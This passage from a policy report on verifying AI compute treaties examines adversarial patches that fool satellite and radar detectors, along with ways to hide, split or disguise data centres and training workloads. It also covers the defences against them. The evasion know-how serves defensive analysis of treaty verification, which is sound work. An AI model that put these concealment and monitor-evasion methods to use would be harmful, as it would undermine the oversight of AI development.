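Shrestha and colleagues did make that comparison in their simulations, using an ordinary decal of the same size. For the four detectors they tested, the ordinary decal alone produced between half and nine-tenths of the patch's apparent success. They then printed the calculated patch, stuck it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them with and without it. In 21 pairs of photographs, at distances equivalent to heights of 21 to 49 metres, the patch never fooled the detector.

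The patch's 21 failures are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate as high as 13.3 per cent (1 − 0.05^(1/21)). If the true rate were the simulated 12.1 per cent, and the photographs were independent, the patch would fail 21 times in a row about 7 per cent of the time. The test was therefore too small to distinguish a useless patch from one that works occasionally. The patch succeeded in one closer photograph, taken from a height outside the simulated range. The researchers warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

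| Test | What the camera saw | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Sheets on or around three cars, from 40 and 60 m | Confidence fell to between 20 and 75 per cent of normal |
| Woo and Lee | The same field data | The same |
| Hartnett and colleagues | Sheets on a Jeep and on the ground, mostly from 120 m | No effect in any frame |
| Shrestha and colleagues | Decals on two model vehicles, equivalent to 21–49 m | No successes in 21 pairs; true rate could be up to 13.3 per cent |

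These results conflict less than they seem to. A pattern calculated for a known model and a known street can hide a car from that model at close range, but the effect disappears easily when conditions change. None of these teams tried to hide a building or photographed a patch from a satellite, so they did not test the case that matters most to a treaty verifier.

Hartnett and colleagues also question why anyone would bother with calculated patterns. A sticker might keep a car from detecting a stop sign, but so would covering the sign with a bag. The false walls and roof on Syria's reactor required no knowledge of any model and also fooled people. A calculated pattern would be worth the effort only if it did something ordinary camouflage could not, such as hiding a building too large or too busy to cover.

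### Radar images and text-prompted models

Ordinary paint does little to a radar image, so an attacker has to change the echoes the radar receives. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, calculated a pattern that partly dims ships in radar images. In a digital test on 100 images, the detector missed 41 per cent of ships with the pattern, up from 4 per cent without it. False alarms rose from one in every 23 images to about one per image. The pattern also weakened five models the team had not used to calculate it.

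Zhang and colleagues' comparison unfairly favors their method over older ones because they placed their pattern exactly on each ship but put the competing patches in random positions. They also did not report what happens if a ship is dimmed by the same amount without the pattern, so it is unclear how much the calculated pattern added.

To produce the effect outside a computer, the attacker would have to jam the satellite as it passed, using a signal shaped to make the pattern appear in the finished image. Zhang and colleagues proposed this but did not try it. The signal would need careful timing, and it would give the verifier another signature to look for. *SRAW-Attack* (2026), which warps radar images instead of dimming part of them, still calls designing effective attacks for radar an open problem.

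Some newer image models take text prompts. Shrestha and colleagues tested one called CLIPSeg, which outlines whatever the prompt describes. With the prompt "a car", their simulated patches made it miss the vehicle in 43 to 56 per cent of cases, depending on the colours they allowed. An ordinary decal did so in 33 per cent. With the prompt "a vehicle seen from above", CLIPSeg failed to outline any vehicle properly even without a patch.

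The wording of the prompt affected CLIPSeg's results more than the pattern on the roof did. CLIPSeg is far less capable than the general-purpose models of 2026, which can describe a whole scene and might flag a strangely painted roof, so its results are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

### Looking for the pattern itself

A pattern that hides a building from one program may be easy for another to detect. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten published patches into satellite images and trained a model to find them. The model scored 0.999 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with both missed detections and false alarms.

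That model had been trained on all ten patches, so Van Etten set a harder test. He calculated 24 new patches to hide cars, vans, trucks and buses in drone images, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. On average the patches lowered the vehicle detector's F1 score from 0.55 to 0.38. But the patch detector scored 0.68, so the patches were easier to find than the vehicles had been without them. Larger and more opaque patches hid vehicles better but were easier to find.

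The patch detector mostly missed two black-and-white patches, scoring only 0.12 and 0.13 on them. Van Etten suspected that they looked too different from the ten patches in its training set. A patch detector learns from known examples, so it can have the same weakness as the monitor it protects. Van Etten pasted all his patches in digitally. Printing and distance would blur a real patch, which could make it harder to find as well as less effective.

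Wang and colleagues rated programs that search for patches less highly. In one example, PAD, a leading program, found and covered only one of two patches, and the car detector still missed the car underneath. Simpler image clean-up also gave little protection.

A treaty monitor has an easier job than PAD, which is meant to remove the patch so that the detector can find the car. The monitor only has to notice the patch and send the image to an analyst, because a strange pattern on a large roof is reason enough to look. Roofs with logos, murals or unusual panels would cause extra false alarms, and Van Etten's tests do not show how many.

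### Training a model to resist patches

Another defence is to train the model so that patches affect it less. The usual method, adversarial training, repeatedly attacks the model during training and teaches it the right answers. This can require a lot of data, and Wang and colleagues found it highly unstable on their small collection of aerial images. Treaty monitors would also be short of training data.

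The proposed alternative, ARMOR, makes two simpler changes to the training images. It blacks out everything around each car, so that the model learns from the car and not its surroundings, and it puts random patches on the cars, so that the model learns to recognize them when their roofs are partly covered. Later training restores the full images, because a model trained only on blacked-out ones starts to detect cars where there are none.

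The team used 780 of Du and colleagues' street images for training and 63 for testing. The table shows the detector's average confidence score for the cars. A score usually has to exceed 0.5 to count as a detection.

| Condition | No defence | Ordinary extra training | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Digital patch, attacker has only the public starting model | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
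| Digital patch, attacker has full knowledge | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Printed patch, attacker has only the public starting model | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.75 |

ARMOR slightly reduced the model's confidence on ordinary images but greatly increased it on patched ones. The other defences in the comparison scored between 0.14 and 0.30 under full-knowledge attacks. On drone footage of a car park, ARMOR scored 0.71 against an attacker with full knowledge, compared with 0.04 for the undefended model.

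ARMOR remained vulnerable to attack. When the team varied its attack, the strongest version reduced ARMOR's average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. Because this is an average, some cars scored lower. ARMOR also performed poorly with motion blur, even without an attack. On footage of moving toy cars, it scored 0.65 on unpatched cars, compared with 0.95 for the model with ordinary extra training. Wang and colleagues think that ARMOR had learned to rely on the car's appearance, which blur changes.

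That reliance could be a bigger handicap in treaty monitoring. A car is recognizable in any setting, but a plain industrial hall may be suspicious mainly because of the pipes, power lines and roads around it. At al-Kibar, the pipes to the river were an important clue. A model trained on buildings with their surroundings blacked out might be harder to fool with a painted roof, but it might also lose some of the evidence that would identify the site.

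### Keeping the model secret

The ARMOR results show roughly how much it helps to keep the finished detector secret. Against the detector with ordinary extra training, an attacker who had only the public starting model and similar training images reduced confidence to 0.36, while an attacker with the finished detector reduced it to 0.14. Secrecy therefore more than doubled the score, but both scores were below the threshold, so the average car would have escaped detection either way. With ARMOR, confidence stayed above the threshold against the less informed attacker, and secrecy raised it by 0.11 compared with the standard full-knowledge attack.

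A verifier that adapts a public model should assume that the inspected state has the same model. The smaller detector that Wang and colleagues tested, YOLOv11n, was harder to fool with a patch calculated on YOLOv3. After ordinary extra training, the patch lowered its confidence only from 0.66 to 0.55. This suggests that changing the underlying model may protect a monitor better than retraining a widely known one.

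Keeping the model secret can also fail unpredictably as a defence. In simulations by Shrestha and colleagues, a printable patch worked best against a model that the attackers had not used to calculate it. That model missed the vehicle in 77 per cent of cases with the patch, but it was already fragile, missing the vehicle in 17 per cent of cases with an ordinary decal. The patch succeeded in only 13 per cent of cases against the outlining model used to calculate it, and in under 2 per cent against a larger model from the same family.

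An inspected state without access to the monitor's scores would not know whether it faced the 77 per cent case or the 2 per cent one, so the attack would be risky. A verifier can make the attack less likely to work by running several models of different designs and flagging a site if any of them finds it, but this would also produce more false alarms.

Secrecy also keeps outside researchers from looking for weaknesses in the model, so the verifier may overestimate how well it works. A sensible compromise is to keep the finished monitor private but have a trusted team attack it with full knowledge of the model, as Wang and colleagues did with ARMOR. If the monitor withstands those attacks, a leak would do less damage.

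## How large a hidden data centre could be

Analysts recognise an AI data centre mainly by the machinery around it, so a painted roof would do little to hide one. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat usually stands outdoors. The smaller the site, the more this equipment looks like that of a hotel or supermarket.

Researchers measure a data centre's size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The largest known site, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.1 million, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks data centres using satellite images and public documents.

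### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish a modern AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling units, which look like boxes with fans on top, cover the roof or surround the building. Backup diesel generators stand in rows beside it. A substation connects the site to the grid. In China the substation is often inside a building, but the cables still come out of that building.

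Construction is visible too. Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to show fans, but they are taken often enough to show when builders clear land and finish roofs. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI's researchers searched the area, found a large patch of cleared ground and matched the buildings there to those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

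Cooling equipment also indicates how much power a site uses. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly the figure in a permit. But they once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

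Some data centres have no obvious fans outside, which are the main clue for analysts. Amazon's standard buildings are an example, yet one can house tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. A builder can therefore leave analysts with little to count even without trying to hide anything. Epoch AI expects Amazon's design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### How the clues fade with size

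In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how well a verifier could find sites of different sizes. The table combines their descriptions with a higher estimate of the largest site's power, taken from a study of underwater data centres.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | Large arrays of outdoor units | Other very large data centres |
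| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Mostly much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43 per cent of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but the row of cooling towers it needs would look out of place beside such a small building. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents doesn't need towers, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

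Electricity records also become less useful as data centres get smaller. AI data centres draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which a verifier could check one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of American businesses with refrigeration or round-the-clock operations use a similar amount of power.

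How much computing a site can get from its power also depends on its chips. Epoch AI's figures for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, imply about 12,400 H100-equivalents for every 10 MW that the computing equipment can draw. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW, or roughly 4,800 per 10 MW. A state using Huawei's chips would therefore need a much more conspicuous site to get the same computing capacity. As chips become more efficient, a given capacity will be easier to hide.

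### Clymer's satellite classifier

The evidence for a detection limit near 10 MW comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a program that classifies buildings in satellite images as data centres or something else. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every facility above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

Four misses are too few to show that small sites are undetectable. A program that found half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could lie anywhere in that gap. Intelligence agencies, with better images and other sources, may be able to find smaller sites.

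However, nobody in the sample was trying to hide a data centre. One of the missed sites, for example, was a small university cluster. The perfect score above 10 MW therefore shows how well the program detects large data centres that look like data centres, but not how many innocent buildings it would flag in a search of a whole country.

### When the state is hiding the site

Once they allow for deliberate concealment, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult to hide. They reason that every detection method has a gap. A verifier could see utility records only with the utility's cooperation, and those records would not show a site that runs on its own generators. The distinctive data traffic of a training run stays on the site's internal network. Sensors that pick up vibration or electromagnetic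 emissions have to be close to the site, so a verifier could use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a whole country.

Combining detection methods makes a hidden data centre easier to find, because a building that looks ordinary from above may still use an unusually large amount of electricity. Large sites also employ more people, any of whom might reveal the secret.

The range of 10,000 to 100,000 is a judgement about these gaps. No one has tested it by hiding a site of that size and having analysts search for it, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not investigate concealment in depth.

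### Counting chips instead of buildings

A hidden data centre needs advanced chips, which very few companies can make. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, produces almost all advanced logic chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. A verifier can therefore estimate how many chips exist, subtract those it can trace, and treat the remainder as the most a state could have hidden.

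Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips are unaccounted for. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

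These "chips" are probably H100-equivalents, the unit Epoch AI uses. Its *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts 660,000 H100-equivalents at roughly 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million.

A cap of one million is very loose. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Meta's main AI laboratory was using about that much computing capacity in December 2025, and Anthropic slightly more. The cap is also ten times the size of the site that Koopmanschap and Barten already consider difficult to hide, so the physical clues currently set a tighter limit than the chip records do.

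The cap is also imprecise. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, most of its estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Errors for different chips may partly cancel, but a 5 per cent error in the total would still be a million H100-equivalents. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity also belongs to companies for which there is no full breakdown, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracing owners.

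A verifier could also know who owns chips without knowing where they are. If China were the inspected state, a verifier who attributed 1.12 million H100-equivalents to Chinese customers would know how much to look for, but not which buildings to visit.

### What smuggling shows about the records

Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have got around the restrictions. Epoch AI estimated the total smuggled in two ways. It added up known cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for undiscovered cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China by their likely sales, which gave about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

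The range is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that comes to light could be from 10 to 80 per cent. In one alleged case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's physical count at the company's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. Epoch AI estimates that the missing 50,000 chips amount to about 111,000 H100-equivalents, enough to fill the largest site in the table above. No one has established that the chips went to China.

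Trade records can reveal similar gaps. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Smuggling shows that large quantities of chips can disappear from the records of the country trying to control them. Those chips are not necessarily in secret data centres. Many sellers handled dozens or hundreds at a time, and buyers may have put them in ordinary commercial buildings.

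### Newer counts

404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported that Epoch AI's map of data centres covered about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2025. By 3 December 2026 the map covered an estimated 46 per cent (range 30 to 79 per cent). The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States.

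Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to 2 million H100s. The total of 20.2 million is therefore well out of date, and if the untraceable share stays the same, the amount a state could hide will grow with the total.

A treaty could stop that growth by tracking every new chip from the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that the verifier would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began.

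### Under the sea

A state might try to hide chips from satellites by putting them underwater. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could train a model on 100,000 H100-equivalents this way. Underwater data centres already exist, but they are small. Microsoft ran 864 servers on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, using 240 kW. Training on 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, or 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. No independently verified underwater pod has reached 2 MW.

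Powering and cooling an underwater data centre would be manageable. Submarine cables already carry gigawatts, and Microsoft's first test pod, which was cooled by seawater, used only 3 per cent of its power for cooling.

Maintenance is the main obstacle. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers off Orkney failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land, probably because the pod was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside to dislodge parts. But it had no AI chips and did not need the dense network that connects them during training. Technicians on land regularly reseat connectors and clean optical fibres by hand. When Meta trained a model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 chips would be interrupted about 47 times a day. Software can recover from many interruptions, but a failed part in a sealed pod cannot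 be replaced until a ship lifts the pod out.

A wealthy state could install spare chips and extra connections, but this would be very expensive and cause long delays. It would also have to build and lay everything without being noticed. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require the same kind of pressure vessel, and their shipyards are visible from space. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the heavy power cables. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can spot one that has stopped doing so.

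Those bottlenecks may ease. One company proposes filling pods with liquid at the same pressure as the sea, so the walls would not need to be as strong. Ship tracking would also miss a cable laid before monitoring began.

Once the pods were running, satellites would struggle to find them. Visible light fades quickly in seawater, and radar gets almost no echo from a submerged object. The heat would also be hard to see. Teague and colleagues' calculation amounts to

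temperature rise = heat ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width × depth).

Releasing 200 MW of heat into the top 10 metres of the sea, across a width of 100 metres and in a current of 0.17 metres a second, warms the water by about 0.3°C, which is within its natural variation. In a calm lake, where the water moves at half a centimetre a second, even a widely spaced 150 MW cluster would warm the water by 0.7 to 2.4°C. Thermal satellites are therefore useful mainly for checking lakes and sheltered inlets.

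Underwater microphones could pick up the hum of the transformers, probably from 5 to 20 kilometres away. The verifier would usually have to place them inside the state's territorial waters, which extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so the verifier would still need a sonar survey to identify the source. Placing the microphones and carrying out the survey would both be much easier if the treaty provided for them. Without such rights, the verifier's best chance of detecting an undersea site is during construction, or later when repair ships keep returning to the same spot.

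### Under the ground

Teague and colleagues think a cheat would do better to use a mine or an excavated cavern, or to disguise the data centre as an ordinary industrial building. Technicians can walk into an underground site, lorries can deliver the equipment, and mining explains the digging.

A hidden data centre would still have to release its heat. Removing 100 MW of heat with river water that warms by 5°C would take nearly five cubic metres of water a second, so analysts could look for large pumps and pipes like those that served Syria's reactor. Cooling with air would require large vents and fans. Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow is a poor guide to how well a mountain would hide a data centre, because its centrifuges need far less power and cooling than 100,000 AI chips.

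Koopmanschap and Barten suggest that nearby seismic sensors could detect vibrations from underground cooling machinery, although damping could weaken the signal. Neither study estimates the largest data centre a state could hide underground. Teague and colleagues consider hiding one underground easier than hiding one at sea, so the underground option deserves its own full evasion scenario.

### Many small sites

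The chips also do not all have to be in one place. In ordinary training they exchange results after every step, which requires very fast connections. Low-bandwidth training lets each group of chips work alone for longer and exchange less data, so slower links between distant sites are enough. Koopmanschap and Barten identify low-bandwidth training as one of the trends that will make limits on computing harder to enforce.

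How small the sites could be depends on the limit in the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten compare proposals from 2025 that would ban training runs above 10²⁴, 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ calculations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit calculations a second. If training uses 40 per cent of that capacity, the time a site needs to reach each limit is

time = limit ÷ (number of H100-equivalents × 0.8 × 10¹⁵).

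| H100-equivalents | 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3.5 hours | 1.5 days | 5 months |
| 10,000 | 1.5 days | 2 weeks | 4 years |
| 1,000 | 2 weeks | 5 months | 40 years |
| 100 | 5 months | 4 years | 400 years |

Under the strictest limit, a single container of 100 H100-equivalents could break the treaty in five months. Scher and colleagues, who propose that limit, would therefore monitor groups of chips equivalent to as few as 16 H100s. Under the loosest limit, a state would need about 100,000 H100-equivalents to break the treaty in five months, but it could in principle divide them among 100 sites of 1,000, each with as much cooling equipment as a hospital. The slower connections between sites would probably make the run take longer.

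Splitting the chips up also gives the verifier more chances to find one of the sites. Suppose it has a 50 per cent chance of finding a single site of 100,000 chips. If it has a 10 per cent chance of finding each of ten sites of 10,000, its chance of finding at least one rises to 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If it has only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding each of 100 sites of 1,000, its chance falls to 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰). These probabilities are invented, but they show that splitting helps the cheat only if the chance of finding each site falls at least roughly as fast as the number of sites grows. Sites of fewer than 10,000 chips lack distinctive cooling equipment, which suggests that this could happen.

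The calculation also treats the sites as independent, but they would share suppliers, staff and data links, so finding one could expose others. Unlike traffic within a single large site, their training traffic would also have to cross outside networks, where a verifier might notice it.

Better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, so a treaty would have to lower its limits over time to cover the same dangers. A hidden site too small to matter when the treaty began could become a threat a few years later, even if chip tracking had kept the state from adding chips to it.

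## AI computing passed off as cryptocurrency mining, cloud services or industry

A state that cannot hide a large data centre can instead lie about what it is for. The state may even declare it as a cryptocurrency mine, a factory or a commercial cloud centre. The verifier then knows where the site is but still has to work out what happens inside it.

Cryptocurrency mining, cloud services and industry can each explain the most obvious sign of AI computing, a large electricity load that runs day and night. Measured hour by hour, training resembles "a large, relatively firm industrial load", according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Measurements taken several times a second look quite different, because the chips in a large training run calculate together, then exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker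 and Graham, 2026) puts the drop in power during each exchange at about 30 per cent. A meter that takes at least two readings a second can detect this rhythm, which does not appear on an electricity bill.

### Cryptocurrency mines

Miners earn cryptocurrency by running specialised computers around the clock to verify transactions. A typical American operation has 10,000 to 30,000 machines, and the largest have as many as 100,000, according to EUCI's *Facing a growing crypto-mining sector, the U.S. to require reports*. The machines use a lot of power and give off a lot of heat, so a mine, like a data centre, needs a substation and fans. Both usually have guards as well.

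In *Tracking electricity consumption from U.S. cryptocurrency mining operations* (2024), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) estimated that mining used 0.6 to 2.3 per cent of the country's electricity. It had identified 137 mining sites, and Koopmanschap and Barten give their combined capacity as 10,275 MW. But TechSpot reports that this total covers only the 101 operators that answered the agency's questions. If each operator answered for one site, the average capacity was about 100 MW per site, roughly what 100,000 H100-equivalents need.

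The EIA had locations for only 52 of the 137 sites, and it later dropped its emergency survey of miners. In April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Cryptocurrency Mining and the Electricity Sector* still listed better counting and tracking of mines as an option for the government. A state that wants to cheat is unlikely to give a foreign verifier a better list than the EIA had.

An inspector who got inside could tell a Bitcoin mine from a training site almost at once. Bitcoin mining chips do only one kind of calculation, cannot train a model, and come from different suppliers than training chips. Bitcoin machines also work independently, so they need only a modest internet connection, while training chips need a dense internal network. Teague and colleagues cite a design for 8,192 chips in which 256 switches connect to 36 others, and such networks need technicians on site to fix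 the links.

The clues outside the building are weaker. Heatmap reports that Bitcoin mines in Texas can collect large payments for shutting down when electricity demand is high. A mine that can stop at any time has little need for the rows of backup generators found at AI data centres. Its machines are also usually less densely packed, so fans alone can often cool them. Generators, large chillers or power use that never falls when the grid pays for cuts would therefore be good reasons to ask questions about a supposed mine. None of them is proof, because a miner can turn down the payment and an AI operator can pause a training run.

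Legitimate conversions to AI computing make the label "cryptocurrency mine" even less reliable. In 2024 Core Scientific, an American mining company, agreed to refit several of its sites to host Nvidia chips for CoreWeave, a cloud company. A converted mine keeps its land and grid connection, so a verifier that classified the site only once, before the conversion, would mislabel it. A treaty could require states to report conversions. If a state had reported none, new chillers at a supposed mine would count as an undeclared change.

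### Factories

Smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants also draw steady power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that a 10 MW load is visible to a utility but blends in with customers like these.

Teague and colleagues judge that disguising a data centre as an ordinary industrial building is easier than putting it underground, and much easier than putting it underwater. The equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments, staff can come and go without attracting attention, and construction needs no unusual ships or digging. They accept that such a site may be easier to find once it is running. They did not test this judgement, which comes at the end of a study of undersea sites.

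It may also understate how hard it is for a data centre to pass as a working factory for years. A smelter takes in ore and ships out metal, and a paper mill takes in wood and gives off steam, but a data centre takes in electricity, perhaps water, and occasional equipment deliveries. Its waste heat leaves as warm air or water, far cooler than furnace exhaust. Analysts could therefore check a site by counting lorries and trains or by comparing its heat with that of a real plant. A chip factory would be the most convincing cover because it also has large cooling equipment, tight security and technical staff, though it needs regular deliveries of gases and chemicals.

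Secrecy about a site's purpose is poor evidence of cheating, because honest companies are secretive too. *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (Kainz, 2025) describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposed data centres in 14 US states. In most cases, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies.

In Mason County, Kentucky, a man who would not give his name offered a farmer $10 million for land for an "industrial development". Five months after the farmer refused, officials said that a developer was considering the county for a data centre. Records from the local power cooperative showed that a new customer had asked for upgrades to supply 2.2 gigawatts to a data centre by 2031. Power contracts may be the best single check on whether a supposed factory is a data centre, unless the inspected state controls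 the utility.

### Cloud services

A cloud data centre that rents out AI computing has the same chips, cooling, internal network, staff and suppliers as a training site, and it can be used as one. Its chips can run customers' AI queries in the afternoon and train a forbidden model that night. Nothing outside the building has to change, so even perfect satellite images would not show what the chips are doing.

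Measurements of power and network traffic can pick up some differences between training a model and using it to answer requests, which is called inference. Inference draws more power when customers are busy, while training runs close to the limit throughout. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centres in which training at its peaks left only about 3 per cent of the equipment's rated power unused, compared with 21 per cent for inference. Inference also sends a stream of data in and out of the building, while most training traffic stays inside.

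The size of a job is a less useful clue. Large training runs occupy thousands of chips for many days, so they would stand out among the jobs of a cloud company's ordinary customers. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes this test as unlikely to work between states, because the inspected state is in effect the only customer and decides how to divide its work into jobs.

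Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, distinguish cheating by a customer who rents chips from cheating by an operator who owns them. The customer does not control the machines, so the cloud company can watch for hidden training. The owner controls both the machines and the software that reports on them, so a verifier can trust those reports only if the hardware prevents tampering.

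Baker and colleagues therefore want verifiers to account for the use of known data centres from inside, through the group's proposed checks on chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would capture all traffic entering and leaving a data centre, so that separate computers could replay the requests and check that the answers match. Secret communication links would have to be ruled out by other means.

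### Recognising training from its power use

Early research on recognising computing jobs did not consider deception. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022), for example, supplied labelled recordings of ten neural-network designs so that programs could learn to tell the designs apart. Four studies from 2026 also tested their own detectors against attempts to mislead them. An operator can disguise training by changing its rhythm or mixing it with permitted work, but this usually makes the training slower or less efficient.

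In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 chip. Their program sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari instead used readings that chips already report, such as power and temperature. Their examples included cryptocurrency mining on AI-capable chips, but not on the specialised machines that fill most Bitcoin mines.

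Both of those programs learned from examples of AI training. The program in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learned only from recordings of the declared work, and flagged anything that looked different. Kimpson, Baker and Graham's program worked at the level of a whole site, looking for the once-a-second pulse and following it as it sped up or slowed down.

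| Study | Data | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Readings from nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current into one chip | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra check |
| Kimpson | Current into one chip | At least 99.9% of recordings flagged | At least 99.9% flagged |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | At least 96% detected in five minutes | 87% detected within a day |

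The weak results in the first two rows came from disguises that were new to the programs. A treaty verifier should expect to face new disguises too. Gargiulo and Kulp recovered most of the lost performance by adding a check for the brief dip in power when a model's weights update. The disguises they tried cut training speed by 28 to 69 per cent.

Kimpson's program looks better because it did not have to learn to recognize disguises. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the test used one chip and one small model, and the simulated cheat did not adapt to the detector. The method also depends on an honest recording of the declared work. At the same false alarm rate per chip, a site with 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, so a verifier would have to combine the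 chips' results before anyone looked at them.

A busy cloud centre would be especially hard to monitor this way. When Kimpson left one permitted task, reading customers' prompts, out of the training examples, the program flagged every recording of that task. If customers brought in new kinds of work each week, the program would keep flagging it.

A meter for the whole site avoids wiring up every chip, and Kimpson and colleagues found that hiding from it took a lot of extra computing. Their five-minute test had a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, which would mean about three false alarms a day at every honest site. Combining a day's readings cut false alarms to roughly one honest site in a thousand. The most effective disguise still escaped detection in 13 per cent of runs, but it needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model, so a cheat would have to nearly double the number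 of chips or the length of the run.

These figures come from simulations, because companies keep power measurements of whole sites private. The team estimated the disguise's overhead by training a very small model, and the overhead may differ for a large one. The meter detects a regular pulse rather than training itself, so cloud work done in regular batches or factory machinery cycling at the same rate could also set it off.

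### Why states resist the inspections they would need

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the harder it is to tell a weapon from civilian technology, the more intrusive monitoring has to be. Whether states accept this depends on what else inspectors would learn. If the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, an inspection meant to check one rule can expose many other secrets, so states refuse it.

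Long-range rockets show the first half of the argument. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, but the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans asked to inspect both, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s missiles sat in silos, while space rockets were larger and flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe point out that missiles and space rockets had become easier to tell apart, though better satellites also helped.

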